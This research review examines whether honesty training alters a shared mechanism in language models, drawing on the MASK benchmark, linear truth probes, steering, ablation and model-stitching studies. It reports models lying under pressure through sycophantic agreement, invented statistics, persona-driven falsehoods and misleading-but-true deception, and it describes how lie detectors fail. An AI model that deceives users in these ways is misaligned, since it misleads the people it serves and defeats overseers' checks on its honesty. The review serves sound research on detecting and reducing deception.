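# Internal evidence that honesty training changed a shared mechanism in a language model

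## Honesty training and how a model's internals are read

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is honest when its statements match what the model itself represents as true. Developers fine-tune models to be more honest, and a model trained on honest answers to one kind of task sometimes becomes more honest on kinds that were not in its training data. Training may have changed a shared mechanism, meaning one internal component or pathway that affects honesty on many kinds of task, or it may have instilled several separate habits that happen to cover the tasks tested. The model's replies can look the same in both cases, so researchers also examine the numbers the network computes while producing a reply.

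### Honesty and accuracy

A model can have the right answer available and still give a wrong one. In an example from *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly picks helium on a multiple-choice science question but picks hydrogen when the prompt adds the user's opinion that the answer is hydrogen. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) defines the factual kind as a shift from correcting a user's verifiably wrong claim to accepting it.

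The second reply is inaccurate because hydrogen is the wrong answer, but it is dishonest only if the model still represents helium as the answer while it writes "hydrogen". A model that repeats a false fact it learned from its training text is inaccurate but honest.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that counts correct answers is therefore a poor substitute for a test of honesty.

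MASK, the benchmark behind those figures, checks whether a model's statements under pressure match its own beliefs. Each of its 1,500 examples has a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to assert something false, and neutral questions about the same fact. The testers ask the main neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program records a lie if the claim made under pressure doesn't match the belief. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of examples with a lie.

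The pressure comes in six kinds, including requests to continue a misleading draft, invent statistics and stand by an earlier falsehood. Lie rates among ten prominent models in the 2025 paper ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The best scores on the benchmark's later leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, are about 96%.

The score can rise without the model giving more honest answers, because it counts a reply as "not a lie" if the reply is evasive or concerns a fact on which the model has no stable belief. Scale Labs put such cases at roughly 25–35% of responses. For example, a model that lies on 40 examples out of 100, answers honestly on 40 and evades on 20 scores 60%. If training turns 20 of the lies into evasions, the score rises to 80%, although the model still answers honestly on only 40. The labels are also noisy. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by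 hand, they agreed with the automatic pipeline on 86.4%.

### Honesty training and what a gain leaves open

Honesty training is any fine-tuning meant to make a model's statements match what it represents as true. In the supervised form, the model learns to imitate honest replies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes two layouts for this data. In the first, a single exchange ends with an honest reply, often after a system prompt that encourages dishonesty. In the second, the assistant answers dishonestly, the user asks whether that answer was honest, and the assistant admits that it was not. Training applies only to the last, honest turn.

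With preference data, the developer supplies pairs of replies to the same prompt, and training makes the more honest reply more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them for honesty, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight directly. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it, BA, where B and A are thin matrices. The layer then uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the width of B) is 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

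A model trained for honesty may also do better on a held-out test, one with a kind of task or pressure absent from the training data. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that models trained to admit their errors also became more forthcoming in settings far from the training data, including tests in which the model is asked about a hidden objective. But in those tests an honest confession also meant breaking the instruction hierarchy, the rule that some instructions outrank others, so a model that had only become less obedient would have improved too.

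Prompting alone can also raise honesty scores, which is another reason for caution. Ren and colleagues put a short instruction to be honest and truthful ahead of the system prompt, and the MASK score of Llama-2-7B rose by 12.2%. LoRA adapters trained to push the model's activations toward honesty raised the score by only 6.6%, although on the larger Llama-2-13B the adapters did better than the instruction (13.1% against 8.8%). So some of the honesty was available before the honesty training, and a trained model may have learned little more than to act as if that instruction were in every prompt. What it learned could still generalise widely and might even run through a shared mechanism, but the test score doesn't show whether it does.

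### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA-2-7B, for instance, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

Each layer adds an update to a running sum called the residual stream, whose value at a given layer and token is an activation. Some of the update comes from attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

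Researchers can overwrite activations as well as read them. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes. Chen and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying the activation at the final prompt token from the run without a user opinion into the run with one. Patching began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12, but the answer became readable in the residual stream only after layer 16. The user's opinion thus reaches the final token several layers before the model's answer is settled, and the reply alone would not show this.

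### Probes and directions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs the model on statements labelled true or false, records an activation x for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

p(true) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The usual fitting method is logistic regression. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far x lies along it.

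There is an even simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺), average those of the false ones (μ⁻), and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why this difference of means can be a better choice than logistic regression. Suppose the model encodes truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature, which helps it classify the examples but means w no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means avoids this tilt because a feature that varies independently of truth averages out.

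To judge a probe, researchers often use AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance level is 0.5. Here are six statements with invented scores (w·x + b, before σ):

| Statement | Label | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | true | 2.1 |
| Gold is a metal | true | 0.8 |
| Nine is larger than four | true | −0.3 |
| Lima is in Kenya | false | 0.4 |
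| Whales are fish | false | −0.9 |
| Two is larger than six | false | −1.6 |

Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs. The true statements that scored 2.1 and 0.8 rank above all three false statements. The true statement that scored −0.3 ranks above two false statements but below the one that scored 0.4. The probe ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

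Accuracy also depends on a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the probe gets four of the six statements right. Adding 2 to every score, as might happen if fine-tuning moved all the activations a little way along w, puts every score above zero. The probe then labels all six statements true, and accuracy drops to three of six. The AUROC is still 8/9, because the order of the scores has not changed. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC over accuracy for this reason in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. This choice matters even more when researchers apply a frozen probe, fitted before training, to the trained model instead of refitting it.

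### The first truth probes

The idea that a model's activations might reveal more than its answers took shape in late 2022. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a probe that needed no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each yes-or-no question out twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a small loss:

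[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Assigning 0.5 to every statement and every negation would also minimise this term, so the second term penalises that and pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero.

The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, a modest gain over the 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The result for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, is more telling. When the prompt opened with wrongly answered questions, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). However, the loss has no term for truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method may find some other prominent feature that differs between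 the two versions.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to labeled data, assembling 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. The labels recorded whether a sentence was true, and many of the sentences came from the researchers' tables rather than from the model, so most of the work is about falsehood rather than lying, despite the title. Later critics found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not".

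Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets with that failure in mind, including negated statements and pairs of opposites such as "larger than" and "smaller than". In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. To check that the probes were not just detecting how probable the text was, the researchers trained another probe on likely versus unlikely text, and it did worse than chance on some of the datasets.

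They then tested whether the model uses these directions. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's verdict moved toward "TRUE", on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the verdict on a true statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well. A probe can therefore classify statements accurately using a direction that has little influence on the output. Because their statements were simple, it is also unclear whether the direction represents truth or something close to it, such as "commonly believed". Researchers disagree over whether a single direction represents all kinds of truth.

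Steering means adding a direction v to a model's activations h while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. The activations become h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) steered with an honesty direction. In their demonstrations, adding it turned lies into honest answers, and subtracting it made a model place the world's highest mountain in the United States. The same kind of steering raised a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model's score from 35.9% to 42.4% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA measures correctness, so this is a gain in honesty only if the model already represented the right answers.

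### Representing a falsehood and representing deception

A model may represent that a statement is false without representing that the model itself is misleading someone, or the reverse. When a model reads a false sentence in a user's essay, it can represent the sentence as false even though it isn't deceiving anyone. Conversely, Marks and Tegmark mention a dishonest expression of opinion ("I like that plan"), which is deceptive but isn't a false factual statement of the kind they study.

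Finding a truth direction also requires different data from finding a deception direction. The first requires statements that anyone can check, while the second requires examples of the model itself being honest and being deceptive. Zou and colleagues produced such examples by instructing a model to be honest or dishonest about statements, and the resulting direction separated the two conditions in over 90% of held-out examples. But in a longer scenario, their detector also responded to the phrase "say that I did better" in a reply where the model admitted to a bad grade and was only discussing the temptation to lie. The direction seems to respond to discussion of lying as well as to lying itself.

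Probe results are also hard to interpret when a model is instructed to lie. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements incorrectly. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. Linear probes could still predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False" under every instruction. But when an instruction reverses about nine in ten answers, a probe that predicts the model's answer is almost the same as a truth probe with its sign flipped, so its accuracy does not show whether the activations represent the statement's truth or the answer the model is about to give.

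It is harder to tell which replies are lies when the model was not explicitly told to lie. Hopkins and colleagues collected lies that models told under pressure, and about 25% of the labels changed when a second model reviewed the borderline cases. They also note that a model asked to play a company spokesperson may represent "I am playing a character who would deny this", which is not the same as representing a lie.

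Honesty training could leave a model's truth representation unchanged and alter only the coupling, which is how much the model's statements depend on that representation. A truth probe would then give the same readings before and after training, even though the model had become more honest.

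## What would count as evidence of a shared mechanism

Honesty training could raise a model's score on a held-out test through stronger coupling or in at least four other ways. Some measurements would differ depending on which explanation is right, but others that sound informative would give the same result under several of them.

### Five explanations of a held-out gain

Training may have changed a representation that many tasks share. The model might now separate true statements from false ones more cleanly, or it might have started to represent its own deception. Either could change without the other, because a model can deceive without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open-source models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

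Alternatively, the representation stayed as it was and its coupling to the output grew. A toy model with invented numbers shows how. Let t be the model's internal reading of a statement (+1 for true, −1 for false), let u be the pressure in the prompt (+1 if the user wants to hear "true"), and let the model answer "true" whenever

s = c·t + b·u

is above zero. For a false statement that the user wants confirmed, t = −1 and u = +1. With c = 1 and b = 1.5, s is 0.5 and the model lies. If training raises c to 2, s falls to −0.5 and the model answers honestly. Lowering b to 0.5 has the same effect on this answer. Either way t now outweighs the pressure, and a probe that reads t gives −1 before and after.

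Honesty training may instead have changed several separate habits, such as correcting users' mistaken opinions and not inventing statistics. If the held-out test resembles one of the training tasks, these habits would improve the score without any shared mechanism. This is possible, since *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) identified truth directions specific to one domain as well as general ones.

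A late output filter would act only in the last layers. It might make phrases like "I was wrong" more likely regardless of what the earlier layers computed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites findings that the features most critical for following instructions are in the final layers, so such a filter is plausible. If it acted on every task, it would literally be a shared mechanism, but it wouldn't have to depend on any representation of truth.

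Finally, the model's beliefs may have changed. Suppose a model represents a drug as unsafe but calls it safe under pressure. If fine-tuning teaches the model that the drug is safe, its statement under pressure now matches its belief, and MASK records no lie even though the model's answer hasn't changed. Ordinary training on correct answers can also make a model's beliefs more accurate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers can't reward honesty directly when they can't see what a model believes, and that a model rewarded for true answers may still be dishonest outside its training distribution.

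Changed beliefs are the easiest of the five to check. Researchers can ask the neutral questions before and after training and compare honesty only on facts where the belief stayed the same. Ren and colleagues found that large models' answers pass consistency checks more often, so this method works better on them. A real change of belief should also change the beliefs that follow from it and leave unrelated ones the same. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) measured both properties.

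### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation, the table shows what to expect if it alone were true. Direction similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles). It can compare one task's direction before and after training, or the directions for two tasks.

| Explanation | Frozen probe | Refit probe | Direction similarity | Ablation | Model diff |
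|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representation changed | Reading changes on many tasks | High on many tasks, perhaps higher than before | Lower between before and after; perhaps higher between tasks | Removing the new direction cancels the gain on many tasks | A few changed features, active on many tasks |
| Coupling grew | About the same | About the same | Near 1 between before and after | Removing the truth direction costs more honesty than it did before training, on many tasks | Changes in the components that carry truth or pressure to the answer |
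| Local habits changed | Differs from task to task | Differs from task to task | Low between the changes on different tasks | Removing one task's direction cancels the gain on that task only | Many changed features, each active on one task |
| Late filter changed | The same until the last layers | The same until the last layers | Near 1 until the last layers | Removing the truth direction earlier on leaves the gain; restoring the old last layers cancels it | Changes in the last layers only |
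| Beliefs changed | Flips on the facts that changed | Tracks the new beliefs | Near 1 | Removing the truth direction has about the same effect as before training | Changes tied to particular facts |

If a frozen probe works as well after training as before, the result is consistent with stronger coupling, a late filter, or local habits that act after the model has represented the truth. It is therefore mainly evidence against a changed representation.

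Better performance from a probe refit after honesty training is also weak evidence. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that after five models were fine-tuned on incorrect answers, probes separated honest from dishonest conditions with an AUROC 0.162 to 0.275 higher than probes on the original models. Separability can therefore rise without honesty training. The rise may only mean that fine-tuning left a signature in the activations that a probe can detect.

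Ablation is the best way to tell a shared mechanism from a set of local habits. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes the basic version, in which researchers remove a candidate truth direction while the model judges a true statement. If the direction encodes truth, the model's "Yes" should flip to "No". A flip shows that the model uses the direction, but not that training changed anything, so researchers need to run the ablation on the model from before training and the model from after. Suppose honest answers on a held-out test rise from 50% to 80% with training, but only from 46% to 52% with the direction removed. Then 24 of the 30 points gained depended on the direction. If the same direction accounts for most of the gain on several dissimilar tests, and the model still answers neutral questions correctly without it, local habits are an unlikely explanation.

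Another design measures how a single intervention affects two behaviours. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) used this design to test whether a model's explanations of its behaviour draw on the same computation as the behaviour itself. The researchers chose pairs of questions that had the same kind of hint but led the model to behave differently. They patched activations from one question into the other and measured how far the answer and the explanation each moved toward the source question's output, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (all the way). To study honesty, a researcher could apply one patch and check whether the model's resistance to a user's wrong opinion and its readiness to admit an error change together.

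### Why an unchanged probe doesn't count against success

Training can change a model's behaviour while leaving a component that drives it almost intact. In an early example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) identified vectors in the weights of GPT2-medium that push its output toward insults and swearing. The model was then trained on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations using direct preference optimization, a common way to train on preference data. Its toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly moved, and every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. Many tiny changes across the layers had together shifted the activations away from the regions that trigger the toxic vectors, so someone who examined only those vectors would have concluded that training did nothing.

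*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) offers a case closer to honesty. It studies ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, using negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, a probe fitted to these statements separated true from false perfectly. The models' own answers, converted to AUROC, scored only about 0.71 in OLMo 2 and 0.27 in Apertus, the latter worse than chance. After supervised fine-tuning, both scores were above 0.99, and refit probes were still perfect. The base models' mistakes weren't lies in any ordinary sense, and the fine-tuning wasn't honesty training, but the answers improved while the probes' accuracy stayed the same, as the coupling explanation predicts.

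Laubrock also used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another, to check whether the change was in the last layers. A hybrid that took the first 8 of OLMo 2's 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model answered at least as well as the fine-tuned model. When the first 16 layers came from the base model, the hybrid did no better than the base model. The improvement therefore depended on the changes to layers 9 to 16, which rules out a filter confined to the end of the network.

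Fine-tuning did, however, change how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement. When Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 12, only at the tokens of the statement itself, the patch transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same kind of patch never transferred more than 23%. A probe fitted on plain statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") ranked the negated ones backwards in both base models, with AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. Refitted on plain statements after fine-tuning, it ranked the negated ones correctly (0.69 and 0.98). This probe therefore shows a large change in the same models where another choice of probe shows none.

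The same study gives a reason to doubt that coupling is a single quantity that rises or falls across all tasks together. Post-training made the models worse, on average, at saying whether a human or an AI had written a text, although probes could detect the difference. In a further experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments on news texts to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were inverted on chat messages, where they matched the output of a probe trained on news. Stronger coupling helps on a held-out task only if the representation behind the answers tracks the correct answer on that task.

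### Dispositions and their internal bases

A model could have a disposition to be honest even if researchers looked for a shared mechanism and found none. The standard philosophical example of a disposition is fragility, the tendency of a glass to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) distinguishes a disposition from its causal basis, the property that, together with the blow, is enough to break the glass. Fragile things can have different bases, such as an irregular atomic structure or weak bonds between molecules.

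Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson take this as evidence that a disposition is distinct from its basis. Prior and Jackson later developed the view that fragility is the second-order property of having some property or other that causes the object to break easily. David Armstrong identified dispositions with their bases. Stephen Mumford takes a position between these views, holding that each instance of fragility is identical to an instance of some basis, but that fragility in general is not identical to any basis.

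The argument from different bases compares different objects, whereas honesty training raises a question about one model on different tasks. Extending the argument to a single model seems to be a small step. A fragile object may break when struck, twisted or shaken, and the same microstructure need not be responsible each time. Similarly, a model could resist flattery through one pathway and admit errors through another, and still tend to be honest across many circumstances. On Armstrong's view, it might be more natural to say that the model has several dispositions rather than one, but its honesty would still cover the same range of circumstances.

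A shared mechanism would add a reason to expect that honesty on tested tasks extends to untested ones. If one pathway produces honest answers on ten kinds of task, that is some evidence that the model will also answer honestly on an eleventh kind that uses the same pathway. The eleventh kind would need its own test if each of the ten relied on a separate pathway.

The inference from behaviour to disposition can also go wrong. A glass in packing material is fragile but won't break when struck, and philosophers call the packing a masker. A system prompt that orders a model to lie might mask an honest disposition in the same way. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if a bystander who hated the sound tore it apart. Philosophers call this bystander a mimicker. A late filter looks more like a mimicker, although the comparison is imperfect because the filter is part of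 the model and the bystander isn't part of the dish. To rule out mimickers, David Lewis required that a fragile thing break through a direct and standard process. If honesty is saying what the model itself represents as true, the standard process presumably runs from that representation to the statement. Evidence about the coupling between the two therefore bears on the disposition, even when it doesn't point to one mechanism for all tasks.

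### When an internal state counts as a belief

All of this assumes that researchers can tell what a model represents as true. Some theories of belief require little internal structure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for a dispositionalist, believing something consists in having suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) accordingly tests whether attributing beliefs to a model predicts its outputs, and leaves open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Researchers who run probing studies need more than predictive success, because they claim to have found such a state.

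In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued that the early probes had not found a representation of truth. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. The classifiers were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate, below chance, on negated versions of such facts. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. They also rebuilt the contrast-consistent search of Burns and colleagues, using pairs of sentences with and without "not", and the probe reached a very low loss but was only 50–57% accurate. At the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, so it had learned to detect the word "not".

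They doubted that better data would solve the problem. Researchers can label only uncontroversial statements, and on those, truth coincides with properties such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Dropping the labels and asking only for coherence doesn't help, because for any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" thus satisfies the same constraint as a probe for truth. Their last objection is that a probe can extract accurate verdicts that play no part in what the model does. They compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares.

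Herrmann and Levinstein returned to the problem in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes four requirements for a belief-like representation. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise true beliefs can't help to explain why the model performs well.
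- Coherence: they should be consistent across rephrasings and logical combinations. A model that "believes" seven is larger than two should not also "believe" that two is larger than seven.
- Uniformity: one decoding method should work across subjects. If the truth direction reverses between cities and numbers, that counts as two methods.
- Use: the model should draw on the representation when it produces text. If a researcher pushes "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, a model asked what to take out in the rain should stop recommending the umbrella.

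Uniformity is the requirement closest to a shared mechanism, and Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic. A model might track the truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. Marks and Tegmark had found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, which Herrmann and Levinstein took as weak evidence against uniformity.

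A model that computes the truth and then writes the opposite can still fully meet the use requirement because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, having more true beliefs also helps a model that is trying to deceive. Removing such a model's truth direction should disrupt its lies as well as its honest answers. An ablation study therefore has to measure whether the model's statements become more or less truthful, not just whether they change.

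The objections from 2023 have been partly answered. The failure on "not" can be fixed, since probes fitted to negated statements can separate true ones from false ones perfectly, as in Laubrock's models. The objection that probes may track properties that coincide with truth has held up better. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes it tested failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came under the same persona prompt. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that imagining is also a representational state, though unlike belief it isn't held to a standard of truth. A probe could plausibly detect what a character would accept and miss what the model itself takes to be true.

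Interventions can test whether a model uses the information in its representations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed information from a model's representations and checked whether its predictions changed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that moving a statement's representation along a "belief direction" partly determines the position along that direction of statements that follow from it or contradict it. But the same directions also responded to irrelevant context.

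Language models may still have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that training a model to predict the next word doesn't settle how it does so, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness and humans still track the truth in many domains. Their scepticism was about the detectors, and it still has support. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to lie and checked their hidden beliefs through their written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

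### One update with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a single result should count. Let S be the claim that training changed a shared mechanism, and start with a probability of 0.3. If a result has probability p when S is true and q when it is false, then

P(S given the result) = 0.3p / (0.3p + 0.7q).

Suppose a frozen truth probe gives the same readings before and after training. Stronger coupling through a shared pathway predicts this result, but so do several local habits that act later in the network. If the result has a probability of 0.6 under either explanation, a prior probability of 0.3 for the shared pathway stays at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.42) = 0.3.

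Suppose that removing one direction cancels the gain on five dissimilar held-out tests and leaves answers to neutral questions intact. If this result has probability 0.6 with a shared mechanism and 0.1 without one, it raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.3 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72.

With the same numbers, failing to find such a direction lowers the probability of S from 0.3 to 0.16, because the failure has probability 0.4 if S is true and 0.9 if it is false. If the search covered only one layer and would have found an existing mechanism just 20% of the time, the failure has probability 0.8 under S and lowers the probability of S only to 0.28. Two independent successes, each six times as likely if S is true, would raise the probability of S from 0.3 to 0.94, but two ablations of nearly the same direction are not independent and should count for little more than one.

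## Whether models have a common representation of truth or deception

Honesty training can change a shared representation of truth or deception only if the model already has one or the training creates one. Researchers usually look for such a representation by fitting a probe to one kind of truth or lie and testing whether it transfers, unchanged, to another kind. Neither success nor failure is conclusive. A probe may fail to transfer because it was fitted to a direction specific to its training data, even though a more general one was available.

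A probe that works on a second dataset may only have detected a prompt format that the two datasets share. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's lies about geography, and it perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, every lie followed the same role-play prompt, and every honest answer followed a short direct question. Nyoma points out that the probe may have learned to recognise the role-play prompt.

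### Truth and negation

Probes fitted to affirmative statements often misjudge negated ones, which Levinstein and Herrmann counted as evidence that the probes had not found truth. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) gave a good explanation for this failure of transfer. They proposed that models do represent truth, but in two dimensions. In models including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, they found a two-dimensional subspace in which true and false statements separate. One dimension tracks truth, and the other depends on polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated).

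A made-up example shows how this can mislead a probe. Suppose each statement has two coordinates. The first is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, and the second changes sign with polarity.

| Statement | Coordinates | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
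| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A difference-of-means probe fitted to the two affirmative statements points along (1, 2). It ranks the negated statements backwards, although the first coordinate shows whether each of the four statements is true. A probe fitted to all four points along (1, 0) and makes no mistakes. This example is consistent with Laubrock's results for base models, in which a probe fitted to plain statements ranked negated ones backwards.

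The classifier in *Truth is Universal* distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. So, at least for factual statements, a failed transfer is compatible with a common representation. But a common representation of factual truth isn't enough to show that honesty training changed a shared mechanism, because that claim also covers what the model says when it has a reason to lie.

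### Five types of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, covers both facts and lies. The researchers assembled true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Each type had about 1,200 statements, except the ethical one, which had 4,000. Most of their experiments used a logistic regression probe on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the reply.

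They added two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions to establish its own answer, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model dropped its own answer for the user's. In the matching honest case, the user favoured the answer the model already believed. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell lies from honest replies just by detecting agreement.

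The other dataset, expectation-inverted lying, starts with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user expects falsehoods, so the researchers counted true statements as lies.

Each probe was nearly perfect within its own domain (AUROC above 0.95). Probes trained on one of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. They also transferred to some existing tests of strategic deception, but were close to chance (about 0.55) on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance.

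The sycophancy failure is stronger evidence against a shared mechanism than the other one. In the sycophancy case, the model contradicts its own earlier answer, and a probe for factual truth barely detects this. The other failure involves true statements by a model told to play a dishonest person. Such a model disobeys the instruction but still says what it represents as true. If a probe trained to label these statements as lies learned truth with the labels reversed, it should do worse than chance on ordinary facts.

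### Comparing directions with Mahalanobis cosine

Ying and colleagues also found that plain cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two probe directions, only moderately predicted transfer between the probes' domains. It was near zero even for most pairs of domains that transferred well, because it treats all 8,192 dimensions of the activation space equally, although the activations vary appreciably along fewer than 100. A probe's weights in the other dimensions can be mostly noise, since they hardly affect its scores.

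The remedy is to weight each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, the Mahalanobis cosine between directions w_A and w_B is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / [√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)].

Take the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their plain cosine is

(1 − 9) / (√10 · √10) = −0.80,

which suggests that they nearly oppose each other. But suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.1 along the second, so that Σ = diag(100, 0.1). The Mahalanobis cosine is then

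(100 − 0.9) / (100 + 0.9) = 0.98.

Almost all the variation in either probe's score comes from the first dimension, where the two directions agree, so the probes rank statements in nearly the same order.

In a straight-line fit across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The high R² is not very surprising, because the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. When the probe trained on the test domain is almost perfect, its scores are close to the labels, so correlating the other probe's scores with them is nearly the same as measuring how well that probe works on the test data.

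Using directions derived from ten families of role-play questions, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, also found an advantage for the weighted cosine, though a smaller one (an R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

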